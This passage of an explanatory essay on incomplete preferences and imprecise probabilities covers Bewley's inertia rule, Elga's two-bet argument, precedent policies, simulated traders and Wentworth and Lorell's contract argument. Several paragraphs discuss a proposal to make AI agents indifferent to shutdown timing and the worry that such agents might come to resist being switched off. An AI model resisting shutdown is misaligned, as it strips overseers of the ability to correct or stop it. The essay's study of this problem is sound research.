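Thornley responds by considering two cases. If the agent realises that R+ may follow D, it can estimate the probability and include the offer in its plan. If it has no idea that R+ might follow, missing R+ is like not buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. This shows no defect in the agent's preferences, and the agent has no reason to change them because it does not know what it missed. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* also attributes the lost gain to the agent's ignorance, and notes that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it were indifferent between R and D.

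This answers the charge of irrationality, but it is less useful to someone designing an agent. A designer may know roughly which offers the agent will meet, even if the agent doesn't, and could give it preferences that do well on those offers. *Why Not Subagents?* argues from the designer's position that filling in the missing preferences in advance would be worthwhile.

### Whether earlier choices narrow later ones

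Rules that depend on past options have another drawback. Under the memory policy, an agent that has turned down R+ for D must refuse R from then on, even though it cannot compare R with D. After many such choices, it might have no freedom left, and it would then behave as if its preferences were complete.

Thornley accepts that this could happen. It would take a long history, since for every incomparable pair the agent must have turned down something better than one of the two. Until then, its choices can show that it finds two options incomparable. Suppose it declines to swap R for D, later makes that swap, and then refuses to swap D for R+. The first two choices rule out a strict preference between R and D, and the third rules out a tie, so no complete ranking can explain all three.

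Such gaps in preference matter in this debate because of a proposal for AI safety. *The Shutdown Problem* suggests training AI agents to lack a preference between outcomes in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. Thornley (2025) develops the idea further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. If later choices filled in the missing preferences, the agents might begin to resist.

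In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) separately objects that this training makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral between the two lengths chooses between them at random. Collecting fewer coins differs from missing R+, because the neutral agent does not prefer the longer game and so loses nothing by its own standards.

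*Invulnerable incomplete preferences* argues that narrowing does not occur when the agent knows which offers are coming. The agent chooses a whole plan at the start, and carrying it out adds no new preference. The paper's example is a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could have gone the other way. A critic can reply that this merely moves all the narrowing to the first moment, after which the agent acts as if it had a complete ranking. That is a fair description of how the agent acts within the plan, but it might choose differently if it faced the problem again.

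The paper proves that unforeseen offers do not narrow the agent's choices if they lead only to outcomes it already knew it could reach. Offers that bring new outcomes can narrow its choices, but the paper also proves a limit on this narrowing. The proof sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The best outcome in each class always remains available, so the agent keeps at least as many options as there are classes.

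This limit suits the shutdown proposal, where outcomes with the same shutdown time can form a class. It does not apply to Bewley's agent in the weather example, because such classes exist only if comparability is transitive. That agent can compare R with S and S with D, since it prefers both R and D to S, but it cannot compare R with D.

A weaker theorem applies because it requires only transitive preferences. The agent can choose freely among incomparable holdings as long as no possible outcome is better than any of them. This guarantees little when the holdings are bets for money, because a trader can always improve a bet by adding a dollar in each state. If the agent turns down the improved bet for something incomparable, it can no longer accept the original.

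## Offers that gain only when taken together

In the last example, Bewley's agent missed an extra dollar because the second trader dealt only with people who held D. The agent can miss a sure gain even when no trader imposes such a condition.

### Two tickets and a sure dollar

Suppose the agent starts with S = (10, 10). One trader sells a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and another sells a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. Each charges $4.50.

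| Purchase | Change in payoff (rain, dry) | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | (5.50, −4.50) | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| Dry-weather ticket | (−4.50, 5.50) | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Both tickets | (1, 1) | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The agent declines the rain ticket because it has an expected loss of 50 cents at the prior 0.4, and declines the dry-weather ticket because it has the same expected loss at the prior 0.6. Whichever ticket is offered first, the agent ends with (10, 10), although buying both would have given it (11, 11). If one trader offers both tickets as a package for $9, the agent buys it, because the package adds a dollar whether or not it rains.

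An agent with a single prior never declines both tickets. Their expected gains add up to $1 at any prior, so at least one is positive. Such an agent buys the rain ticket if its probability of rain is above 0.45 and the dry-weather ticket if it is below 0.55. Bewley's agent can decline both because the rain ticket has no expected gain under one of the agent's priors and the dry-weather ticket has none under another.

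The sure gain can be as large as $2. The agent will only buy either ticket for less than $4, so it declines both at $4 each, even though the pair would cost $8 and pay $10. This $2 is the gap between its buying and selling prices for the rain ticket, because buying one ticket amounts to selling the other. If the traders returned every day for a hundred days with tickets at $4.50, the agent would pass up a sure $100.

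A seller has a reason to bundle the tickets, because they can bring in almost $10 as a package but less than $8 when sold separately.

### Why the order of additive offers does not matter

Although the agent misses the dollar, the order of the offers has no effect on what it ends up with. This holds for any number of additive offers as long as utility is linear. Let h be the agent's holding and x a bet that someone offers to add to it. At any prior p,

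E_p[h + x] − E_p[h] = E_p[x].

The holding h cancels, so the agent accepts x if and only if E_p[x] is positive for every p in its set, whatever it has accepted or declined before. It therefore accepts the same bets in every order and ends with the same holding, which is its first holding plus the sum of those bets. The proof assumes that the set of priors stays the same and that the agent can afford every bet it wants. If it might run out of cash, an early purchase could prevent a later one.

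The result explains the order effect in the swaps between S, R and D. Relative to S, R = (16, 8) adds 6 dollars in rain and loses 2 in dry weather, while D = (8, 16) does the reverse. If traders offered these changes as additive bets, the agent would accept both in either order and hold (14, 14). With swaps, it had to give up R to get D, so taking one kept it from adding the other.

The same independence costs the agent its sure dollar. Suppose it already had the rain ticket, and so held (15.50, 5.50). Adding the dry-weather ticket would give it (11, 11), but it would still decline, because its current holding is worth $11.50 at the prior 0.6. As with the swaps from R to D to R+, knowing about both offers in advance does not help, because the agent can predict this refusal. It gets the dollar only if it applies the inertia rule to whole plans.

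### Elga's argument against sets of probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a pair of bets like this to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has a single probability for each event. The agent in the example thinks the probability of some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, lies anywhere from 10% to 80%. Its utility is linear in dollars. It receives two offers in quick succession:

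- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming and that its opinion about H will not change between them. Accepting both bets guarantees $5. If p is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is $12.50 at the prior 0.1 and −$5 at 0.8. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is −$7.50 at 0.1 and $10 at 0.8. An agent that applies the inertia rule to each bet declines both. Elga's interval is wider than this result requires. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is just wide enough, because A is worth zero at 0.6, B is worth zero at 0.4, and Bewley's agent requires a strict gain.

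Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet. Agents with a single probability always do, since they accept A if the probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. Elga then considers the rules that an agent with a range of probabilities might follow.

Many published rules, including those of Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, allow the agent to decline both bets. The inertia rule is even worse by Elga's standard, because it requires the agent to decline them. An agent that acted on the midpoint of its range, here 45%, would accept both, but it would also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if evidence can determine the ticket's price this precisely, there was no good reason to deny that it can determine a precise probability.

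Declining A might instead narrow the agent's range to 60–80%, so that it then accepts B. Elga replies that this makes people change their opinions without evidence. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain just by putting on the poncho.

The remaining proposals do not change the agent's beliefs. One requires an agent that declines A to plan to accept B and to follow that plan. The other lets the agent decline either bet but counts declining both as irrational. Elga objects to both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation in which Sally has declined A and is now offered B with one in which B is the only bet ever offered. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, so rationality cannot permit her to refuse B in one and forbid it in the other. Elga adds that if Sally does not mind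 breaking plans, a bare rule against doing so is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

These demands conflict. If an agent would decline each bet on its own, and its answer to one does not depend on the other, it must decline both. By the proof above, Bewley's agent meets both conditions when its utility is linear. It treats B the same way in both of Sally's situations, as Elga requires, and forgoes the $5 as a result. A defender of sets of priors must therefore reject Elga's premise or let the answer to one bet depend on the other.

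### Letting one bet affect the other

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case ranking, which compares options by their lowest expected utility. At first it seems to fail in the same way, since A could be worth as little as −$5 and B as little as −$7.50. But an agent that looks ahead can work out how it will respond to B. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation for Elga's range:

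| First choice | Lowest expected value if it accepts B | Lowest expected value if it declines B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | $5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Declined A | −$7.50 | $0.00 |

The agent will accept B if it has accepted A, and decline B if it has declined A. Its first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets. Elga (2012) conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credited Teddy Seidenfeld with pressing it in correspondence.

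Foresight helps this agent but not Bewley's because the worst-case value of a bet depends on what the agent already holds, even when utility is linear. B is risky on its own, but for an agent with A it removes all the risk. The drawback is that the order of offers can matter. Suppose a short-sighted worst-case agent holds (10, 10) and can buy the dry-weather ticket for $3.50 and the rain ticket for $4.50. If the dry-weather ticket comes first, the agent buys it, since (6.50, 16.50) is worth at least $10.50, then buys the rain ticket and finishes with (12, 12). If the rain ticket comes first, the agent declines it, since (15.50, 5.50) might be worth only $9.50, then buys the dry-weather ticket and finishes with (6.50, 16.50). Bewley's agent finishes with (6.50, 16.50) in both orders.

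Elga's response to the concession was that the worst-case ranking has other costs, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The weather example can show how this happens:

1. An agent with $4.50 can swap it for a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. The toss is independent of the weather, so the ticket is worth $5 under every prior and the agent swaps.
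2. Suppose that before the swap someone tells the agent whether the coin "matches" the weather, meaning heads with rain or tails with dry weather. Given a match, the probability of heads equals the probability of rain. Given a mismatch, it equals the probability of dry weather. Either could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.
3. Whatever the news, the ticket might now be worth only $4, so the worst-case agent keeps its $4.50. It would have paid almost 50 cents not to hear the news.

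Bewley's agent has the same problem if it starts with the cash, because after the news it cannot compare the ticket with $4.50. The news splits one good swap into two, one made if there is a match and the other if there is a mismatch. As with the two weather tickets, but at half the stakes, each swap judged before the news loses 25 cents at one end of the range of priors and gains 75 cents at the other. Together they gain 50 cents under every prior.

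In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler questions the premise that rational agents must accept at least one of the two bets. An agent that declines both ends up worse off than if it had accepted both, but it never chooses directly between those two outcomes, so the usual principle against choosing dominated options does not apply. Chandler also formulates a weaker version of Elga's principle, which the worst-case ranking satisfies. This version covers only agents that are certain they will choose rationally later, know their own priors and remember what they did.

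This does not rescue the unanimity ranking. Chandler shows that the weaker principle still rules out *Maximality*, which permits any option that no alternative beats under every prior. The proof uses an agent with two priors, one that gives H probability 1 and one that gives it probability 0. Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of accepting B, whatever it does about A. Under the first prior, declining A has an expected gain of $7.50 and accepting it has an expected loss of $2.50, so the agent may decline A. It may then decline B too, because B loses $10 under the second prior.

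Mahtani has a different objection to the worst-case reply. An agent without a precise probability will often waver, and may accept a bet that it would decline five minutes later on the same evidence. Such an agent cannot predict its answer to B, so it cannot begin the calculation in the table. Mahtani thinks proposals based on plans or sequences can still work, because they require the agent's behaviour to conform only in special cases like this one. Bewley's agent does not waver, since the inertia rule fixes its answer at every price, and its problem is instead that it can predict its own refusal.

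Later rules depend on whether a single prior in the set supports a whole sequence of choices. Sarah Moss has the agent "identify with" one prior and seldom switch to another. Susanna Rinard counts a sequence as definitely impermissible if no prior in the set supports it. Rohan Sud has the agent avoid any first step that belongs to such a sequence. No prior supports declining both A and B, so all these rules forbid it. But Seamus Bradley shows in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* (2019) that they also forbid a pattern of choice that sets of probabilities were meant to explain.

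The example adapts Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". Both choices avoid unknown odds. No single prior supports both, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. If the choices come in quick succession, the three rules prohibit this pattern, whereas the worst-case ranking requires it. Bewley's agent makes these choices only if it already owns the bets on red and "not red". If it starts with the bets on blue and "not blue", it keeps those.

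Elga's premise is hard to reject for an agent that knows both bets are coming. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, but declining both bets still leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, with nothing in return. This counts against applying inertia to one offer at a time in those conditions, but not against having a set of priors, because an agent with the same set accepts both bets if it applies inertia to plans. Elga's objection about Sally applies to that agent too, since its answer to B depends on whether it bought A as part of a plan, but this dependence, though odd, costs the agent nothing.

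### Short-sightedness with one prior

An agent with complete preferences might also mishandle a pair of bets. Consider a short-sighted agent with the single prior 0.5 whose utility is the square root of its dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. It starts with (49, 49) and receives two additive offers. Bet X adds 120 dollars in rain and costs 40 in dry weather. Bet Y costs 48 dollars in rain and adds 72 in dry weather.

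| Bets accepted | Holding | Utility (rain, dry) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (49, 49) | (7, 7) | 7 |
| X only | (169, 9) | (13, 3) | 8 |
| Y only | (1, 121) | (1, 11) | 6 |
| X and Y | (121, 81) | (11, 9) | 10 |

If X comes first, the agent accepts it and then accepts Y, which now insures it against dry weather. If Y comes first, the agent declines it, because the gain in dry weather wouldn't make up for losing 48 of its 49 dollars in rain. It then accepts X and finishes with (169, 9), which it likes less than (121, 81). Its preferences are complete, so the order matters only because it judges Y without considering X. If it knew X was coming, it would accept Y.

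This agent can also turn down both halves of a sure gain. From (49, 49), it declines a bet that adds 51 dollars in rain and costs 48 in dry weather, because the expected utility of (100, 1) is only 5.5. It declines the mirror image of that bet for the same reason, although the two bets together would have given it (52, 52). Here too, foresight is enough to secure the gain, because the agent can predict before accepting the first bet that it would accept the second once it held (100, 1).

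| Agent | Can the order of additive offers matter without foresight? | Can it decline both halves of a sure gain without foresight? | Does foresight prevent that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, linear utility | No | No | Not needed |
| One prior, diminishing marginal utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set of priors, linear utility, inertia at each step | No | Yes | No |

The order effect in the second row comes from short-sightedness. In the third row, the agent misses the gain because its preferences are incomplete and it judges each step separately, so it misses the gain even when it can see both offers coming. An agent with a set of priors and diminishing marginal utility can have both problems.

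### Two goods held at once

The same problem can arise without any uncertainty about the world. Suppose an agent collects bicycles and scores each from 0 to 1 for speed and for comfort. It prefers one bicycle to another only if the first scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. The two scores have the same role here as the two end priors had for bets.

An agent owns two bicycles, scored for speed and comfort: a = (0.8, 0.2) and b = (0.2, 0.8). One trader offers c = (0.3, 0.9) for a, and the agent declines because c is slower than a. Another trader offers d = (0.9, 0.3) for b, and the agent declines because d is less comfortable than b. Taking both trades would have left the agent better off, since d is better than a on both scores and c is better than b on both. If each trader had asked for the other bicycle, the agent would have accepted both trades and would now own c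 and d.

Comparing whole collections still gives the agent no reason to make the first trade. To prefer c and b to a and b, it would have to match each bicycle in the new pair with one in the old pair that is no better. It can't match c with a, because c is slower. If it matches c with b, it has to match b with a, and b is slower than a. The new pair is therefore incomparable with the old one, and so is every other pair the agent could reach with one trade.

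An agent that owns a single bicycle and receives open offers never ends with something worse than an offer it turned down. Mandler concluded in 2005 that keeping the status quo is safe in simple settings like this one but not in more complex ones. The supplement to *Choices without preferences* calls the unsafe cases "incoherence traps".

That paper compares keeping the status quo with a policy of treating past choices as precedents. Under the precedent policy, an agent decides its first trade between incomparable options arbitrarily, but later choices must agree with earlier ones and with whatever follows from them by transitivity. If it keeps a when offered c, it must then treat a as at least as good as c. Since d beats a and c beats b, it must also rank d above b, so it accepts the second trade and finishes with a and d. If it accepts c instead, nothing follows about d and b, so it may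 finish with c and b or with c and d. In neither case can it finish with a and b, the only pair of the four that is worse than another.

The policy would also prevent the agent from declining both weather tickets. If the agent declines the rain ticket at $4.50, it must afterwards trade as if the probability of rain were 0.45 or less. At those probabilities the dry-weather ticket is worth at least a dollar more than its price, so the agent buys it. This resembles the narrowing proposal that Elga rejected, but a precedent restricts the agent's choices without changing its beliefs about the rain, so the poncho objection does not apply. The objection about Sally still applies, because the agent might have declined the same dry-weather ticket if nobody had offered it the rain ticket first.

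### A million simulated traders

The supplement tests how often these differences matter when offers are random. Each simulated agent holds two goods, and each good has two scores between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent can trade one of its goods, picked at random, for a new good with random scores. Each comparison gives two agents identical offers for 50 rounds, but the agents follow different policies when the old and new goods are incomparable. The three policies are choosing at random, keeping the status quo, and following precedents, with a random choice when no precedent applies. The simulation repeats each comparison a million times and counts how often one agent's goods *dominated* the other's. One agent's goods dominate if they can be matched with the other's so that they are at least as good in both matches and strictly better in at least one.

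Keeping the status quo did almost as well as following precedents. The precedent policy dominated status quo keeping in only 0.34% of runs, and the reverse never happened, so random offers seldom lead an agent into traps like the one with the bicycles. Both policies often dominated random choice. Random choice never dominated the precedent policy, but it dominated status quo keeping in 0.24% of runs, presumably when the random choices happened to match those that precedents would have produced.

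The small advantage of precedents also depends on a perfect memory. In a second set of simulations, the agent had a 1% chance in each round of permanently forgetting each precedent, so a precedent from the first round had about a 60% chance of lasting to the end. Status quo keeping sometimes dominated the precedent policy, and very rarely random choice did too. When the chance of forgetting rose to 10%, status quo keeping gained a much larger advantage because it needs no memory. The supplement also reports that precedents hold up better if the agent declines incomparable trades until a precedent requires it to accept, which combines the two policies.

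These percentages do not measure how different the final bundles are. When neither bundle dominates, the agents may own quite different goods that their shared preferences cannot rank. The rates also don't rank the policies overall. According to the supplement, one policy could often dominate a second, and the second often dominate a third, without the first ever dominating the third.

The simulations also do not measure how often reordering the offers would change the final bundle, because both agents in a pair receive the same offers in the same order. The earlier result on open swaps gives a partial answer for an agent that keeps the status quo. Suppose that k of the offers for one of its two goods beat the good it starts with. The order is irrelevant only if one of these k offers has the highest score on both qualities and so beats all the others. With independent random scores, this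 has probability 1/k, so the order can change the final good with probability 1 − 1/k. If the starting good scores 0.5 on both qualities, about a quarter of the offers beat it, or roughly six of the 25 or so that the agent receives for it in 50 rounds. Reordering could then change what the agent ends up with in about four runs out of five, even though keeping the status quo almost never leaves it with a dominated bundle.

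## A committee with vetoes and a market: random offers and contracts

Bewley's agent makes the same trades as a committee in which each member has a different prior and can veto any swap. Suppose the committee holds R = (16, 8) and someone offers D = (8, 16). A member who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 wants to accept, but a member who puts it at 0.6 vetoes the swap, so the committee keeps R. If it holds S = (10, 10) instead, every member approves a swap for either R or D. The full committee has a member for every prior from 0.4 to 0.6, but a swap passes whenever the members at 0.4 and 0.6 both approve it.

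### Which rankings a committee can reproduce

In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this description applies beyond sets of priors. If an incomplete ranking of finitely many options has no cycles, it matches the choices of some committee with vetoes.

A committee with one member for every completion of the original ranking accepts exactly the swaps that the ranking favours. If the ranking places x above y, all the members do too, so a committee holding y accepts x. If it does not, we can add "y is above x" without creating a cycle and then fill in the remaining gaps, so at least one member ranks y above x and vetoes the swap.

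A smaller committee often makes the same choices. Mathematicians call the minimum number of members the *order dimension* of the ranking, and it is two for the weather example.

This argument shows only that an agent acts as if it contained such a committee. In Bewley's theory, the members all have the same utility function and differ only in their probabilities.

### A market whose choices depend on its past

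Wentworth's main example was a financial market. A market accepts an outside offer if its traders can divide the proceeds so that none of them loses, which gives each trader a veto. *Why Not Subagents?* recounts Wentworth's argument that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function. Its choices depend on how earlier trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

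For example, suppose Ann and Bo bet on the weather. Ann puts the chance of rain on any day at 0.6 and Bo puts it at 0.4, and neither changes their mind. Each starts with 50 dollars and bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. They settle on a price of 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and Ann buys 20 tickets from Bo. If it rains, Ann has 60 dollars and Bo has 40. If it stays dry, the amounts are reversed.

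The next day's price is the average of their two probabilities, weighted by wealth. It is 52 cents after rain and 48 cents after a dry day. An outsider can therefore sell a rain ticket for 50 cents after rain but not after a dry day, although the market has the same two traders and 100 dollars in both cases. Whoever has 60 dollars would refuse to move to the other division of wealth, so the market stays with the division it has, much as Bewley's agent stays with R or D.

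### Two people and a pizza

Wentworth later concluded that a committee with vetoes misses gains that its members could secure by contract. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell, who credit the objection to Nate Soares, illustrate this with two people who have to share a pizza:

| Topping | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
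| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive random offers to swap their pizza for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. If they receive only two offers, the contract changes the result of two sequences. Mushroom followed by anchovy now ends in anchovy instead of mushroom, and anchovy followed by pepperoni ends in pepperoni instead of anchovy. If these sequences are equally likely, the chance of anchovy stays the same, but pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, which both prefer.

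With three offers, the two waivers no longer balance exactly. Assume that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, including one that has already come up. There are then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 equally likely sequences. Without a contract, they end as follows:

- **Sausage: 61.** They accept sausage whenever it appears and never give it up. It is missing from 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, so it appears in the other 61.
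- **Cheese: 1.** They keep cheese only if all three offers are cheese.
- **Anchovy: 21.** In the remaining 63 sequences, the first offer other than cheese is anchovy, pepperoni or mushroom, 21 times each. If it is anchovy, they keep it.
- **Mushroom: 13.** If mushroom comes first, they keep it unless pepperoni follows. The number of sequences without a later pepperoni is 9 if mushroom is the first offer, 3 if it is the second and 1 if it is the third.
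- **Pepperoni: 29.** This consists of the 21 sequences in which pepperoni comes first and the 8 in which it replaces mushroom.

If John always waives the veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, the 21 sequences that reach mushroom first split evenly, with 7 each ending in mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. Anchovy rises to 28 in total and pepperoni falls to 28. If David also always waives the other veto, they end with anchovy only when it appears and neither pepperoni nor sausage does. That happens in 27 − 8 = 19 sequences, and pepperoni rises to 37.

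David's waiver reduces anchovy from 28 sequences to 19. To keep anchovy at its original 21 on average, David can waive the veto with probability q, where 28 − 9q = 21, so q = 7/9. They draw once, before the first offer, to decide whether the waiver applies. Pepperoni then averages 28 + 9 × 7/9 = 35 sequences.

| Arrangement | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese | David's average utility | John's average utility |
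|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 61 | 29 | 21 | 13 | 1 | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Only John waives | 61 | 28 | 28 | 7 | 1 | 3.128 | 2.960 |
| Only David waives | 61 | 37 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 2.960 | 3.152 |
| Both always waive | 61 | 37 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| John always, David 7/9 of the time | 61 | 35 | 21 | 7 | 1 | 3.072 | 3.072 |

The randomised contract changes the outcome from mushroom to pepperoni in 6 of 125 sequences and changes no others, so each person's average rises by 6/125, or 0.048. Both would gain under any utilities that preserve their rankings of the toppings. The contract in which both always waive does not guarantee this, because it makes anchovy less common. If David scored anchovy above 5, and sausage higher still, it would make him worse off.

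### The argument that preferences complete themselves

Wentworth and Lorell extend the method to any finite set of options. They call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the system prefers B to A but cannot compare some third option C with either. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Bewley's agent has strongly incomplete preferences whenever it has more than one prior. For example, it prefers R+ = (17, 9) to R but cannot compare D with either.

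The fix is to add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves C as common as before while making B more common and A less common.

A utility function can already represent preferences that are not strongly incomplete, because it can treat a missing comparison as a tie. In the two-ninths of cases where David keeps the veto, the committee still cannot compare pepperoni with anchovy, but it ranks both above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can give them the same score.

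Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system with such preferences has an incentive to make a contract that removes them. They consider this bad news for proposals to keep AI systems safe by giving them incomplete preferences. They also challenge economists, most of whom, they write, deny that a single utility function can represent a real market. If the economists are right, a broker should be able to arrange the missing contracts and collect a share of the gains.

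### Obstacles to the contract

The pizza calculation is correct, but the general conclusion needs several more assumptions. One is that the contract binds both parties. The table shows a prisoner's dilemma in which David and John each get a higher average by keeping the veto, whatever the other does. Without enforcement, each has a reason to back out.

They also have to agree on which contract to sign. If both always waive, John's average is 3.104 and David's is 3.056. The randomised contract gives each of them 3.072. Both men do better with either contract than with none, but John prefers always waiving and David prefers the randomised contract, so the committee's preferences do not determine how it should complete them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this leaves a bargaining problem and that bargaining can break down.

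They also concede that the argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers. Suppose John is sure that nobody will offer pepperoni. He then gains nothing from David's waiver, and his own waiver could allow a mushroom pizza to be traded for an anchovy one. So John will not sign a contract that includes his own waiver, and David will not sign one that includes only David's.

A milder disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose David expects even offers, but John expects pepperoni one time in twenty, anchovy seven times in twenty and each of the others one time in five. Compared with keeping both vetoes, the expected changes in utility are:

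| Waivers | Change for David, by David's beliefs | Change for John, by John's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Only John waives | +0.104 | −0.102 |
| Only David waives | −0.064 | +0.061 |
| Both waive | +0.032 | −0.033 |

No lottery over these three possibilities gives both people a gain. In each row, David's change plus 1.03 times John's is slightly negative, so it is also negative for any weighted average of the rows. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal acceptable to both, since John would happily bet David that pepperoni won't appear.

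Wentworth and Lorell also concede that John and David ignore future offers when they vote on a pizza, yet sign the contract entirely for the sake of future offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia", but think it can still describe a short-sighted system whose preferences a designer, or evolution, has set in advance. John and David could instead consider what they might later trade each pizza for. Each pizza's value to them would then change as offers run out or news arrives, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

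### Whether the fault lies in the preferences or the rule

Thornley replied that the argument applies to incomplete preferences only when they are combined with one short-sighted rule, under which each member vetoes any immediate loss. Other rules, including Thornley's own, let a far-sighted agent make the intermediate trade without a contract. Applying inertia to plans also allows the trade here. Before the first offer, John and David can compare whole policies, and each prefers the randomised policy to voting on one pizza at a time. If they adopt it, they get the entire gain.

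Adopting the policy commits them for three offers but does not complete their preferences. They could have chosen the policy in which both always waive, and they can still choose it the next time they order. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* makes the same point about plans in general.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but argues that this depends on what the designer expects. Suppose the agent will choose between R and D. Half the time, someone will then offer R+ to an agent that took D. The other half, someone will offer an improved D to an agent that took R. If the designer makes the agent always take R, it will miss R+ half the time. If the agent always takes D, it will miss the improved D equally often, and an agent that chooses at random will also miss one of the improvements half the time. Completing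 the preferences reduces these misses only if the designer thinks one of the two situations is more likely.

Thornley's reply is persuasive about agents that can plan. But the contract argument is still a useful warning to anyone building an agent that judges one offer at a time and will face roughly predictable offers.

### Why priors are not like business partners

Applying the contract argument to Bewley's agent also requires treating its priors as if they were people. Agreement is in some respects easier among priors than among people, because a prior has no interests of its own and cannot break a promise, so the agent needs no enforcement. If a plan is better than doing nothing under every prior, the agent can adopt it.

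In other respects it makes an agreement harder. John can compensate David with cash, and people who disagree about future offers can bet with each other. The agent can't arrange such transfers between its priors, because it uses all of them to evaluate the same holding, and a "payment" from one prior to another would leave that holding unchanged. The remedy that Wentworth and Lorell suggest for differing beliefs is therefore unavailable.

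Such disagreement can block a plan that would otherwise pass. An agent with only two priors, 0.4 and 0.6, might consider the earlier plan of giving up R for D in the hope that someone will then offer R+. The plan gains under the prior of 0.4 whatever happens, but under the prior of 0.6 it gains only if the probability of the second offer is above about 0.62.

Suppose the agent thinks traders are more generous when rain is likelier, so it pairs a 0.6 chance of rain with a 0.9 chance of the second offer, and a 0.4 chance of rain with a 0.5 chance of the offer. The plan is then unanimously better than keeping R. If the agent reverses the pairing, the plan loses 30 cents at the prior 0.6 and the agent keeps R. Both cases use the same probabilities, but the plan is unanimously better only if the second offer is likely under the prior that depends on it.

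### Insurance between traders who each have many priors

Each trader in Wentworth's market has complete preferences, but the market as a whole does not. Economists have also studied markets in which every trader is a Bewley agent. Rigotti and Shannon analysed trade at a single date, and Dana and Riedel extended the analysis to many dates.

A farmer and a hotel owner illustrate the main results. The farmer will earn 16 dollars if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and the hotel owner will earn the reverse. Together they have 20 dollars in either weather, so they could remove all risk by splitting it equally. Each has utility equal to the square root of dollars, so both are risk-averse, and each has a set of priors that put the probability of rain anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the inertia rule, the farmer gives up (16, 4) only for a trade with higher expected utility under every prior.

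| Farmer's holding | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.6 | Compared with (16, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 4) | 2.80 | 3.20 | the same holding |
| (13, 7) | 3.03 | 3.22 | unanimously better |
| (12, 8) | 3.08 | 3.21 | unanimously better |
| (10, 10) | 3.16 | 3.16 | incomparable |

The farmer refuses full insurance because the crop looks too valuable at the prior 0.6. The hotel owner refuses it for the corresponding reason at the prior 0.4. If both used only the prior 0.5, they would insure fully.

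Partial insurance is possible, but the theory does not determine how much. In an *equilibrium*, supply equals demand and no trader can afford anything they prefer to what they get. Suppose a dollar payable in rain costs the same as a dollar payable in dry weather. A farmer with the single prior 0.58 would then choose roughly (13, 7), and one with the prior 0.55 roughly (12, 8). Both priors are in the farmer's set, so at either holding the farmer can afford nothing that is unanimously better. The same holds for the hotel owner at (7, 13) and (8, 12). At these prices, the farmer could end with anything from about 11.50 to 13.80 dollars in rain.

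Dana and Riedel show that this happens generally. If we pick one prior from each trader's set, any equilibrium for traders with those single priors is also an equilibrium for the Bewley traders, so larger sets of priors produce more equilibria. Inertia excludes equilibria in which someone has moved to a holding that is not better than their *endowment*, the holding they started with, but infinitely many can remain.

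To prove that at least one equilibrium with inertia exists, they replace each Bewley trader with one who has complete preferences and maximises the smallest expected gain over the endowment. If ω is the endowment, this trader gives a holding x the score
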